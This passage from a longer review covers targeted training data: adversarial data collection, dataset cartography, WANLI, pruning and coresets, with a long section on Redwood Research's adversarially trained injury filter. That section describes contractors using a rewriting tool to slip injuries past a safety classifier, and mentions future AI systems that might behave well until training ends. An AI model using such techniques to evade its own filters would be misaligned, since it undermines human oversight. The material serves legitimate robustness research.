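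Uncertainty sampling would select the first example and pass over the second. Adversarial writing can therefore find confident mistakes like the one about the bright red square. It probably also finds mistakes close to the decision boundary, since a writer who keeps adjusting one sentence while watching the probabilities may stop as soon as the model's answer changes.

Indirect evidence suggests that many of the errors were not close to the model's decision boundary. In the second and third rounds, the writers tried to fool several copies of RoBERTa trained from different random seeds, with a randomly chosen copy answering each time. RoBERTa models with the same training data scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on the resulting test sets, where guessing would score 33%. If most of the examples had been right beside one copy's boundary, the other copies should have classified more of them correctly.

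The errors were still partly specific to the type of model. After training on the same data, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first round's test, which people had written to fool BERT, and XLNet, another language model, scored 67.6%. On the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa, XLNet scored 50.7% to RoBERTa's 48.9% on one and 48.3% to 44.4% on the other.

### A randomised test on question answering

Writers who try to fool a model may differ from other writers in skill or effort. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowd workers to three groups. Two groups tried to fool a language model (BERT for one, ELECTRA for the other), and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool.

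All the groups worked from the same pool of passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions per passage and marked the answers in the text. They earned $0.75 for the five questions, and those in an adversarial group earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. In total, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

The team built three training sets of 11,300 questions each, all about passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, including those that had not fooled BERT. The third contained ordinary questions. For each passage, all three sets had the same number of questions.

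The team then tested the trained models on three adversarial sets from an earlier project and on 12 other datasets, which included biomedical questions, school textbooks, news and trivia. Averaging the percentages of exactly correct answers across each group of tests gives:

| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, 12 other tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, 12 other tests |
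|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random, from writers trying to fool BERT | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores on adversarial tests by 8 or 9 points. On the 12 other datasets, training on ordinary questions gave both models their best average. One of the 12, DROP, was also adversarial, and RoBERTa did far better on it after training on the random adversarial questions (38.1%) than on ordinary ones (24.4%). Without DROP, RoBERTa's average lead from ordinary questions over the random adversarial ones would grow from 1.3 points to 2.6.

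Questions that had fooled BERT were also worse training data, on average, than a random selection of questions from the same group of writers. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Wrong answer keys may partly explain the worse result, because they make a correct model look fooled and so would be more common among the questions counted as fooling BERT. The team had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

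A narrower range of questions probably contributed as well. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 368 began with "who" or "when", compared with 209 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. BERT may have been good at finding names and dates, which would have given the writers little reason to ask about them. A training set made only of a model's failures then contains fewer of the cases the model already handles well, and those cases still turn up in use. Adding each set to 23,100 existing questions reduced BERT's deficit on the 12 datasets from 9.8 points to 6.1.

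### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

In that experiment, the writers tried to fool the same model throughout. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits would appear only after many rounds of retraining. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used just ten paragraphs from old books as premises and asked only whether each hypothesis followed from its premise.

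One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. After other workers checked the labels, each group had about 7,000 to 7,700 examples left. The main test set was 979 hypotheses that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without a model.

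After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary examples was the most accurate. Its improvement soon slowed, while the models trained on adversarial examples kept improving. After 20 rounds, training on examples aimed at the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary examples, which implies that ordinary examples gave about 79% accuracy. Training on examples aimed at the fixed model gave an accuracy between these two. People scored 93.2%.

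With a fixed model, a writer can reuse a trick that works in every round. Retraining tends to stop old tricks from working, so the writer has to find new ones. The share of hypotheses that fooled the retrained model fell over the rounds, and their grammar became more complex. Complexity stayed roughly level in the other two groups.

By the end, the examples aimed at the retrained model contained 25,600 different two-word sequences, compared with 23,300 in an equal number of ordinary examples. They also had fewer shortcuts, as a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on 69.7% of them and 75.4% of the ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues think that variety and difficulty hurt at first, because a model can learn little from a few hard examples of many kinds, but help once there are enough examples of each kind.

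Trying to fool a changing model thus gave the team broader coverage of the ten paragraphs, whereas trying to fool a fixed model had skewed the questions in the earlier experiment. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because the gains from ordinary examples had almost stopped.

The advantage partly carried over to a different network. ALBERT, which was not used in the collection, scored 85.8% after training on examples aimed at the retrained RoBERTa and 83.1% after training on ordinary ones. Many rounds improved accuracy on familiar paragraphs, but the experiment found no benefit when the premises came from a different distribution. Models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap, and on MNLI examples from unfamiliar sources.

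### Ambiguous examples and hard ones

A model's errors include both examples that it could learn from and examples that have the wrong label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, tried to tell them apart by watching how a model's predictions change during training. Let p₁ to p_E be the probabilities that the model gives to an example's recorded label after each of E passes through the training data. The method computes two numbers:

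confidence = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability = the standard deviation of p₁ to p_E

Three invented examples, each with four passes, show the main types:

| Probability of the recorded label | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

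With two classes, the model's boundary moves back and forth across the ambiguous example during training. The hard example stays well on the wrong side of the boundary, so the model's prediction is a confident mistake, unless the label is wrong. An example whose probability climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 also has high variability, so "ambiguous" doesn't always mean that the prediction is still uncertain at the end of training.

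To see whether low confidence reveals wrong labels, the team reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles. The altered examples moved towards low confidence. A simple detector based on confidence then flagged suspicious examples in the original data, and two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, against 4% of the others. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

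Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new RoBERTa models on different thirds of each dataset and tested them on data from elsewhere. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training data | WinoGrande, tested on similar puzzles | QNLI, tested on Adversarial SQuAD | SNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | MNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.0 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
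| Random third | 85.6 | 78.3 | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| Hardest third | 87.2 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6 | 83.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 |

The ambiguous third beat both a random third and the full dataset every time, though some margins were small. In the WinoGrande experiment, it also beat a third chosen by uncertainty (85.7%). However, the method doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, because it needs a label for every example and a full round of training before it can select any examples.

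A small set of ambiguous examples also wasn't enough by itself. Models trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than chance, while those trained on a random 17% learned the task. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones solved the problem. On similar puzzles from outside WinoGrande, though, models trained on the mixed set did no better than those trained on a random one. Swayamdipta and colleagues leave the best balance of ambiguous and easy examples as an open question.

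### New examples patterned on ambiguous ones

Selection can only rearrange the examples a dataset already has. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used ambiguous examples as patterns for new ones:

1. Train RoBERTa on MNLI's 393,000 examples and pick a seed from the most ambiguous quarter.
2. Find the four examples with the same label that are closest to the seed in the model's internal representation. These tend to require similar reasoning.
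3. Show all five to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and have it write five more in the same pattern.
4. Keep the half of the new examples that appear most ambiguous.
5. Have two people label each one, revising or discarding it if necessary.

In one seed example, a part had a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 wrote a premise in which 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% were occupied.

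Step 4 needs a different measure of ambiguity, since the new examples have no labels yet. The team ran every new example through copies of RoBERTa saved at each stage of its training. They measured how much the probability of each of the three possible labels varied across the copies, and took the largest value.

People revised only 3.5% of the final 107,885 examples, so their main contribution was the labels. If the two people labeling an example disagreed and neither had revised it, the team chose one of their labels at random. Many such examples had no clear answer. For instance, if crime "has dropped by almost half", it is debatable whether it has "not dropped by half". The team had looked for examples that are ambiguous for a model, and some of these were also close to the true boundary, where a single label is partly arbitrary.

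Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI, on WANLI's training set, and on the two together. The table gives the results for six of their eight outside tests:

| Test | MNLI, 393,000 examples | Both, 496,000 | WANLI, 103,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics (varied linguistic problems) | 68.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| HANS (word overlap) | 78.1% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
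| NQ-NLI (answers to search questions) | 62.3% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| FEVER-NLI (fact checking) | 68.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% |

Training on WANLI gave better results than training on MNLI on all eight tests, with about a quarter as many examples. Training on WANLI alone also worked better than combining it with MNLI, except on fact checking. RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool a model, scored 65.7% on NLI Diagnostics and 80.6% on HANS, well below the model trained on WANLI.

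These are large gains from a smaller dataset, but we can't credit them to ambiguity alone. WANLI also differs from MNLI in who wrote the examples, how the team filtered them and how people labelled them. Liu and colleagues didn't test these differences separately because each variant would have required another large, hand-labelled dataset. The most useful comparison would have been to give GPT-3 randomly chosen seeds and keep everything else the same. In the cartography experiment, selecting ambiguous examples from MNLI raised accuracy on NLI Diagnostics by 1.9 points, while WANLI raised it by 4.2. The two studies had different baselines, but the new text probably added to the gain from selecting ambiguous examples.

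Contradictions were hard for GPT-3 to imitate, so they made up only 15% of WANLI's labelled examples even though the seeds were balanced. Certain words, such as "second" and "was", also predicted particular labels for no obvious reason, so a model could use them as shortcuts.

### Results with newer models

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024), Chen and Tanrikulu fine-tuned a small ELECTRA model on only the ambiguous examples from an adversarial set of questions. They report large gains on the whole adversarial set and little loss on other datasets.

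Larger language models have made the original problem less severe. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that recent models of the kind used in chatbots handle distribution shifts in natural language inference much better than models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Fine-tuning can undo some of this improvement. It raised accuracy on data like the training set but sharply lowered it on data from other sources.

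The choice of fine-tuning examples still mattered in those experiments. Prioritizing more complex examples helped on difficult outside tests, while replacing some of the training data with examples written by a language model helped on easier ones. The generated examples were often too simple, and prompting the model to write more complex ones improved results on both kinds of test. Difficult and varied examples therefore remained useful for newer models, although a complex example is not necessarily close to a model's boundary.

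Inference tests have also become less popular, but they are still useful. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), papers announcing new language models stopped reporting results on them after GPT-3 scored poorly on Adversarial NLI. The paper found that the scores of six newer models on five such tests still reflected differences in the models' size and quality.

Newer models can't always supply the difficult examples themselves. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) applies the cartography method to training data written by Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter language model. For sentiment and part-of-speech labelling, the mix of easy, ambiguous and hard examples resembled that in human data. For a task in which one text can have several labels, Gemma produced no hard examples, even though its prompt included an instruction to vary the difficulty.

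## Redwood Research's filter for descriptions of injury

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, used human adversaries to try to build a classifier that would read a story and almost never let through a continuation in which someone gets hurt. This was a harder goal than better average accuracy, which the teams that built adversarial benchmarks wanted. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the classifier and what effect the adversarial examples had.

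### The case for worst-case reliability

Average accuracy is a sensible target when mistakes do little harm and people can correct them, but a poor one when a single mistake could be catastrophic. A filter that fails once in 50,000 outputs would do very well on most tests, yet it would fail 200 times a day in a system that produces ten million outputs daily.

Some failures survive ordinary training because they occur on kinds of input that the training data doesn't contain. Others occur on familiar kinds of input, but too rarely to be noticed during training. Random data fixes these rare failures slowly, since a failure that occurs once in 50,000 outputs appears about twice in 100,000 labelled examples. It may never reveal failures on unfamiliar kinds of input. Redwood hoped that adversarial training on failures that people had deliberately searched for would reduce both kinds.

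In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, the lead author, told Filan that the work was meant as practice for dealing with future AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might behave well until it noticed a clear sign that training was over, or it might misbehave so seldom that the misbehavior would probably never show up in training. The team's two main measures loosely match these cases: how long people searching for a failure took to find one, and how often the filter failed on random stories.

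The approach assumes that people can recognise a failure but that it is impractical for them to check every output once the system is in use. Descriptions of injury in fiction seemed to fit this assumption, and no program could label them.

### The filter and its ordinary training data

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained further on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, DeBERTa V3 (304 million parameters), then scored the new sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to involve an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

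An injury meant any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. The new sentence counted as describing an injury if, on its most natural reading, it introduced one or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. This definition turned out to be very broad. Even a passing remark implying that a character's father is dead can count, so many ambiguous sentences lie near the true boundary.

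The ordinary training set had 166,210 passages, about 10% of which described an injury. The team found that many injury passages by searching for combinations of words that suggested injury, such as "sliced" near the name of a weapon but not near food. Labellers could answer "unsure", and the team treated those passages as describing injuries in training.

### Three kinds of adversarial example

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it as the new examples came in:

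| Kind of example | Number added to training | Share labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided writing | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote passages on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage once its score fell below 0.05, provided they believed it still described an injury. They could write sentences that the story generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience and partly because a future system might deliberately look for gaps in its filter.

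For the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which is much faster than writing new passages. Nearly four-fifths were harmless, so the classifier had been right to accept them.

In the third round, contractors started from a passage that already contained an injury and edited it using a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When the contractor clicked on one, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. The contractor's job was to move the passage toward the classifier's decision boundary by picking changes that lowered the score, while making sure the passage still contained an injury.

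In one recorded attempt, a passage's score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. Most of the drop came from the suggested replacements. The score rose twice after the writer edited the text by hand, once from 0.006 to 0.07. The passage began with a character expecting to search through a hundred bodies, but by the end the bodies could be read as a figure of speech. The edits had moved the passage across the classifier's boundary, but also close to the true boundary between text that describes injury and text that doesn't.

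To measure the effect of each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers on 166,210 passages each. Whenever they added adversarial examples, they removed the same number of ordinary ones at random. The last classifier's training set contained 18,910 adversarial examples, or 11%.

### A threshold of about 0.2%

A classifier usually flags an input when its score passes 0.5. The injury filter was far stricter, because blocking a harmless sentence only meant generating another. Redwood asked people to compare pairs of continuations and used their answers to estimate quality at each threshold. It then chose the lowest threshold at which it could be 95% confident that people would prefer the filtered continuation at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality.

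The thresholds came out between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter blocked any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about one chance in 500 of involving an injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, and 50% to 60% of everything the generator proposed in use. A separate check on 5,000 prompts confirmed that this cost almost nothing in quality:

| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless sentences blocked | Preference for filtered stories | Injuries in filtered stories |
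|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 0.0030% |
| Plus unaided writing | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 0.0049% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 0.0034% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 0.0022% |

Discarding half the candidates does little harm to quality, largely because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed with Filan that filtering would probably do more harm on a task with fewer good options. The test also covered only one sentence at a time, and the loss of quality might grow over a whole story.

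The last column is a weighted estimate, so it differs from the share of injuries that the classifier missed. When a prompt usually leads to violence, the system draws many sentences before the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for an injury to get through. The team therefore weighted each test passage by 1/p, where p is the share of 100 sample continuations of its prompt that the classifier accepted. A passage counts 1.25 times if p is 0.8, and 20 times if p is 0.05.

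### Results on ordinary stories

Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's sentences involved an injury. Filtering with the first classifier cut this to about 0.003%, roughly an 800-fold reduction. That classifier was trained without adversarial examples, so ordinary data and a strict threshold account for nearly all of the reliability the project achieved.

The adversarial examples made no measurable difference. The last classifier's estimated miss rate is slightly lower, at 0.0022%, but all four confidence intervals start at zero and end between 0.0056% and 0.0100%. Among 100,033 test passages, the best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss. If adversarial training had halved the misses, showing this reliably would take more than two million labelled passages. The team also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where there are more misses, and found no meaningful difference.

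Between them, the four classifiers missed only four different passages. Ziegler and colleagues considered only one of these clearly injurious, a sentence that mentions a character who has died. Only the last classifier caught it, but that classifier missed an ambiguous passage that the other three had caught.

Replacing 11% of the ordinary data did no visible harm. In the question-answering experiments described earlier, training only on adversarial questions had done some harm.

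### Results against people looking for failures

The adversarial examples did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose. This table gives the average time that a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | First classifier | Last classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

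Training roughly doubled the time in both cases. The tool made contractors about one and a half times as fast. An earlier, informal test with a single contractor had suggested a tenfold gain, but the final version of the paper replaced that estimate with these figures.

The last classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled the earlier ones. Rewrites that fooled it fooled its predecessors nearly as often, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not fixed. Some protection also carried over between rounds, since contractors using the tool took longer to fool each successive classifier, even before the team had added any tool-assisted rewrites to the training data.

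Many of the failures that contractors found were borderline. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial passages in the test, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones. A misunderstanding with the labelling company left them without an "unsure" option, so they marked many doubtful passages as injuries. One researcher rated the severity of ten rewrites for each classifier without knowing which classifier had missed them. The average fell from 6.0 out of 10 for the first classifier to 4.6 for the last, but with so few passages the trend is weak evidence.

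### The team's reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler published a much less favourable account under his username. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, writes that the project fell well short of its aim. The team still saw failures when it sampled stories at random, and adversarial training had neither reduced their rate nor eliminated egregious failures. He also expresses regret that the team's original announcement gave a misleading impression of success.

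After the paper came out, a member of the team used the rewriting tool to write a sentence that opens with an explicit, violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of involving an injury, low enough to pass the filter. This is only one example, but finding it took about 40 minutes, only about 50% longer than the contractors needed, on average, to find failures that were often debatable.

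### Adversarial examples that the classifier did not fit

The team also checked how well the classifier had learned its adversarial examples. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless. According to dmz, people had labelled 79% of the training rewrites as injuries. The paper gives 62%, and dmz's figure may include the passages marked "unsure".

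A difference in threshold explains the apparent conflict with the paper, which reports very few misses on held-out examples of each kind that a classifier had trained on. Raising a passage's score from 0.1% to 1% is enough to block it at a threshold of 0.18%, even though the classifier still rates it as almost certainly harmless. Training evidently raised the scores of these rewrites a little, but not enough to cross the classifier's ordinary boundary.

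dmz suspects that much of the apparent robustness came from recognising telltale signs of a contractor's rewrite and becoming wary of such passages. If so, the classifier hadn't learned much about which unusual descriptions are injuries, and it would be no safer against failures written in another style. Even the recognition must have been weak. A classifier that could pick out every rewrite, but tell nothing else about it, should have scored each one at about 0.6 to 0.8, matching the share that were injuries.

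A training example changes a boundary as intended only if the model can learn to classify it correctly, preferably for a reason that also applies to other inputs. The post's explanation is that the small models "weren't smart enough to learn that much" from about 6,000 adversarial examples. That number is well below the 18,910 in the paper, probably because it excludes the paraphrases.

In one experiment, showing the classifier these examples three to five times as often hardly changed its performance. The team also tried changing the loss function. The usual loss for an injury is −ln p, where p is the classifier's score, so raising p from 1% to 2% reduces the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. At a threshold of 2%, however, only the first change would fix a failure. Loss functions designed to reflect this produced very similar classifiers.

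Ambiguous labels, a common problem near the true boundary, may have contributed. The team also trained the final classifiers for only one pass through the data, although it repeated injurious passages up to five times. The published experiments don't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of model size.

dmz does not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain the results. The post concludes that robustness is unlikely to come easily in a difficult setting when a team makes many mistakes, and leaves open whether a better-run project on a more tractable task would succeed.

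### How the search shaped the data

The contractors' instructions probably limited what the classifier could learn. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they moved towards borderline cases. The training data then contained many implied injuries but few blatant ones that the classifier missed. dmz is therefore not surprised that blatant failures survived, and suggests rewarding contractors for the most egregious failures they can find.

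Contractors also reused a few tactics, because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted rewrites. dmz recommends collecting many small batches and retraining after each, which is close to what Wallace and colleagues did over 20 rounds. Redwood researchers who used the same tool with different tactics found descriptions of injury that were more direct than those the contractors found, so a classifier that withstands one group's tactics can still fail when another group tests it.

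The thresholds for collecting data and for filtering also differed. Contractors could submit a passage for training once its score fell below 0.05, more than 25 times the finished filter's threshold. A passage that scored 0.03 went into the training set as a successful attack, although the finished filter would have blocked it. Ziegler and colleagues accepted the looser threshold because it produced more data, but they acknowledge that the examples may have been less representative of the filter's actual failures.

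Ziegler told Filan that he would have preferred a narrow definition of injury for testing and a wider one for training. The classifier would then have learned a boundary some way outside the one used in testing. Mistakes about vague hints of injury would have fallen harmlessly between the two, and the test would have counted only clear failures.

The team had also tried other ways of choosing examples. In one, people labelled passages on which several classifiers disagreed, much as in query by committee. Ziegler said that this used labels more efficiently, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper. In another, the team trained a language model to write passages that two classifiers scored very differently. These were often harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and they lacked variety.

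### Adversarial training of larger classifiers

If the small model was the main obstacle, a larger one should benefit more from the same number of adversarial examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found this in a different setting in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. An automated search then added a short string of text to each input to change the classifier's answer. In adversarial training, the classifiers learned from 1,000 examples per round.

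Larger classifiers gained more robustness from each adversarial example, although they needed more computation to become equally robust. They were also often better at resisting a kind of attack they had not been trained on. Both results support the idea that Redwood's data might have improved a bigger model's robustness more, including against attacks unlike the contractors'.

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest classifier and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

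Attackers also kept an advantage at every model size that Howe and colleagues compared. They measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually disappear if the trend continues.

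These attacks avoid one of the main difficulties of the injury project, which was unclear labels. The added text is not supposed to change the correct label. The design of two of the tasks guarantees this, and the researchers checked it on samples from the others. Redwood's contractors, by contrast, changed the meaning of each passage, often until people disagreed about whether anyone was hurt. A larger model may well fit such examples, but their labels would still be unclear.

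## Choosing hard or easy examples from a large dataset

Pruning a dataset means discarding some of its labelled examples before training. It tests targeted data more cleanly than most of the experiments so far, because researchers can keep equal numbers of hard, easy or random examples from the same source and train the same network on each set. Pruning can reduce training time and sometimes improves accuracy, but it can't reduce the cost of labelling because every example already has a label.

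### A student, a teacher and a probe

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out the effect of pruning on a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Each of their P examples consists of N random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A "teacher" perceptron labels the examples without mistakes, so its boundary is the true one. Pruning then has four steps:

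1. Train a "probe" perceptron briefly on all P examples.
2. Compute each example's margin, y(w · x), where x is the example, y is its label (1 or −1) and w is the probe's weights, scaled to length 1.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new "student" perceptron on those examples.

Examples with small margins are hard and those with large margins are easy. An example that the probe misclassifies has a negative margin, so it counts as very hard.

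The best choice depended on P/N, the number of examples per input. When examples were plentiful, keeping the hard ones was much better than keeping a random set of the same size. When they were scarce, keeping the hard ones was worse than random, and keeping the easy ones was better. In between, keeping examples of intermediate difficulty worked best.

### Why the amount of data matters

A problem with two inputs shows why hard examples can help. Points are scattered evenly around the centre of a page, and the true boundary is a horizontal line through the centre, with the positive points above it. The learner knows that the boundary passes through the centre but not at what angle. A positive point directly above the centre is easy and rules out only tilts of more than 90°. A positive point far to the right, 2° above the horizontal, is hard and rules out every anticlockwise tilt of more than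 2°. A similar point on the left does the same for clockwise tilts. A line tilted by t degrees misclassifies t/180 of the points, so these two hard examples limit the error to about 1%.

With 1,000 inputs, the boundary can tilt in 999 independent directions, and 100 examples are too few to rule out most of them. Suppose the learner estimates the direction that separates the classes by averaging its examples, as in the analysis by Ouyang and colleagues. Each example then contributes its margin in the correct direction and random noise in the other 999. If all 100 examples have a margin of 0.1, the noise overwhelms the signal and the error is 49%, compared with 32% if they all have a margin of 2. A random set has an average margin of 0.8 and gives an error of 42%. Easy examples therefore help a learner with little data find roughly where the boundary is, and hard examples help refine that estimate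 once there is enough data.

### How error falls with dataset size

Let α be the number of examples kept per input. Sorscher and colleagues found two different rates:

random examples: error ∝ 1/α

hard examples, with f reduced as the dataset grows: error falls at least as fast as e^(−cα), where c is a constant

With random examples, halving the error always takes twice as much data. At the second rate, it takes a fixed number of additional examples. Deep networks usually improve more slowly than at either rate, with error proportional to P^(−ν) for some small ν. If ν is 0.18, reducing the error from 3% to 2% takes about ten times as much data.

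The second rate counts only the examples that the learner keeps. If f stays fixed, the error falls quickly at first and then returns to the 1/α rate. To avoid this, the developers must choose examples closer and closer to the boundary, which are increasingly rare. About 1.6% of examples have a margin within 0.02 of zero and 0.8% have one within 0.01, so halving the distance means searching through twice as many labelled examples to find the same number.

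The ranking must also be accurate. If the probe's boundary is at an angle to the teacher's, the examples nearest the probe's boundary may not be close to the teacher's. At an angle of 10°, where the probe misclassifies 5.6% of inputs, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

### Results on photographs

Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A deep network has no obvious equivalent of N, so developers would have to find the crossover by experiment. Pretraining seems to let developers discard much more data. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of photographs and fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 did as well as one fine-tuned on all of it, and sometimes better.

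On ImageNet, the gains over random pruning were small. The table shows how often the correct class was among a network's top five guesses:

| Examples kept first | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| Those the network must memorise | 90.2% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| Those on which an ensemble is uncertain | 90.4% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
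| Those least typical of their cluster | 90.2% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Those that most of ten networks misclassify | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.5% |

The memorisation ranking measures how much training on an image raises the probability of its correct label. It beat random pruning by 0.4 to 0.8 points but took a lot of computation. The cluster ranking takes much less computation and doesn't use labels. Ranking by how many networks misclassify an image did worse than random pruning at three of the four sizes. Several of these results come from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

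### Keeping the images nearest a network's boundary

A coreset is a small part of a dataset chosen to stand in for the whole. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Boundary*, built one from the images nearest a deep network's boundary:

1. Train a network on the full dataset.
2. Change each image in small steps by projected gradient descent, and count the steps until the network misclassifies it, up to a limit.
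3. Keep the images that needed the fewest steps.

Their justification is that if the network trained on the coreset gives the same label as the original network on 98% of inputs, the two networks' error rates differ by at most two percentage points. This is true of any two classifiers, so it doesn't show that training on images near the boundary is the best way to reproduce the original network's labels. Only the experiments can test that.

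On CIFAR-10, the method discarded half the images without any loss of accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, the standard version with 1,000 classes, discarding 30% lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report losing less than one point after discarding half of it (in one place they say "over 50%"). Other researchers trained the same kind of network on random halves of ImageNet-1K and got 70.3% or 71.7% accuracy, depending on the training software. Yang and colleagues' network reached about 73.6% on the full dataset, so the method's advantage over random selection at half size is probably only one or two points.

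The method takes a lot of computation. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) counts each step in the distance measurement as one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as training on the image once. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps per image on ImageNet-1K, while their training runs were equivalent to about 60 passes through the full dataset. They trained for the same number of updates regardless of coreset size, so their results don't show what accuracy a shorter run would reach.

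Selection is easier to justify if developers can reuse one coreset to train many networks. Yang and colleagues tested this with half of ImageNet-1K and three architectures. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and Swin is a transformer:

| Network used to choose images | Network trained on them | Accuracy | Loss compared with full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | 76.91% | 0.97 points |
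| Swin | ConvNeXt | 76.52% | 1.36 points |
| ResNet-50 | Swin | 77.03% | 1.43 points |
| ConvNeXt | Swin | 77.64% | 0.82 points |

Only two of the four losses were under one point. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger loss for ConvNeXt to the difference between the two families of networks, but the smallest loss also occurred between families.

The coresets that different networks chose overlapped by more than 50% at every size. This is stronger evidence of agreement for small coresets, because two random halves of a dataset also share about half their images. Random coresets of 10% would share only about 10% of their images, so a 50% overlap at that size would mean that the networks largely agreed about which images were near the boundary.

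### Coverage when little data remains

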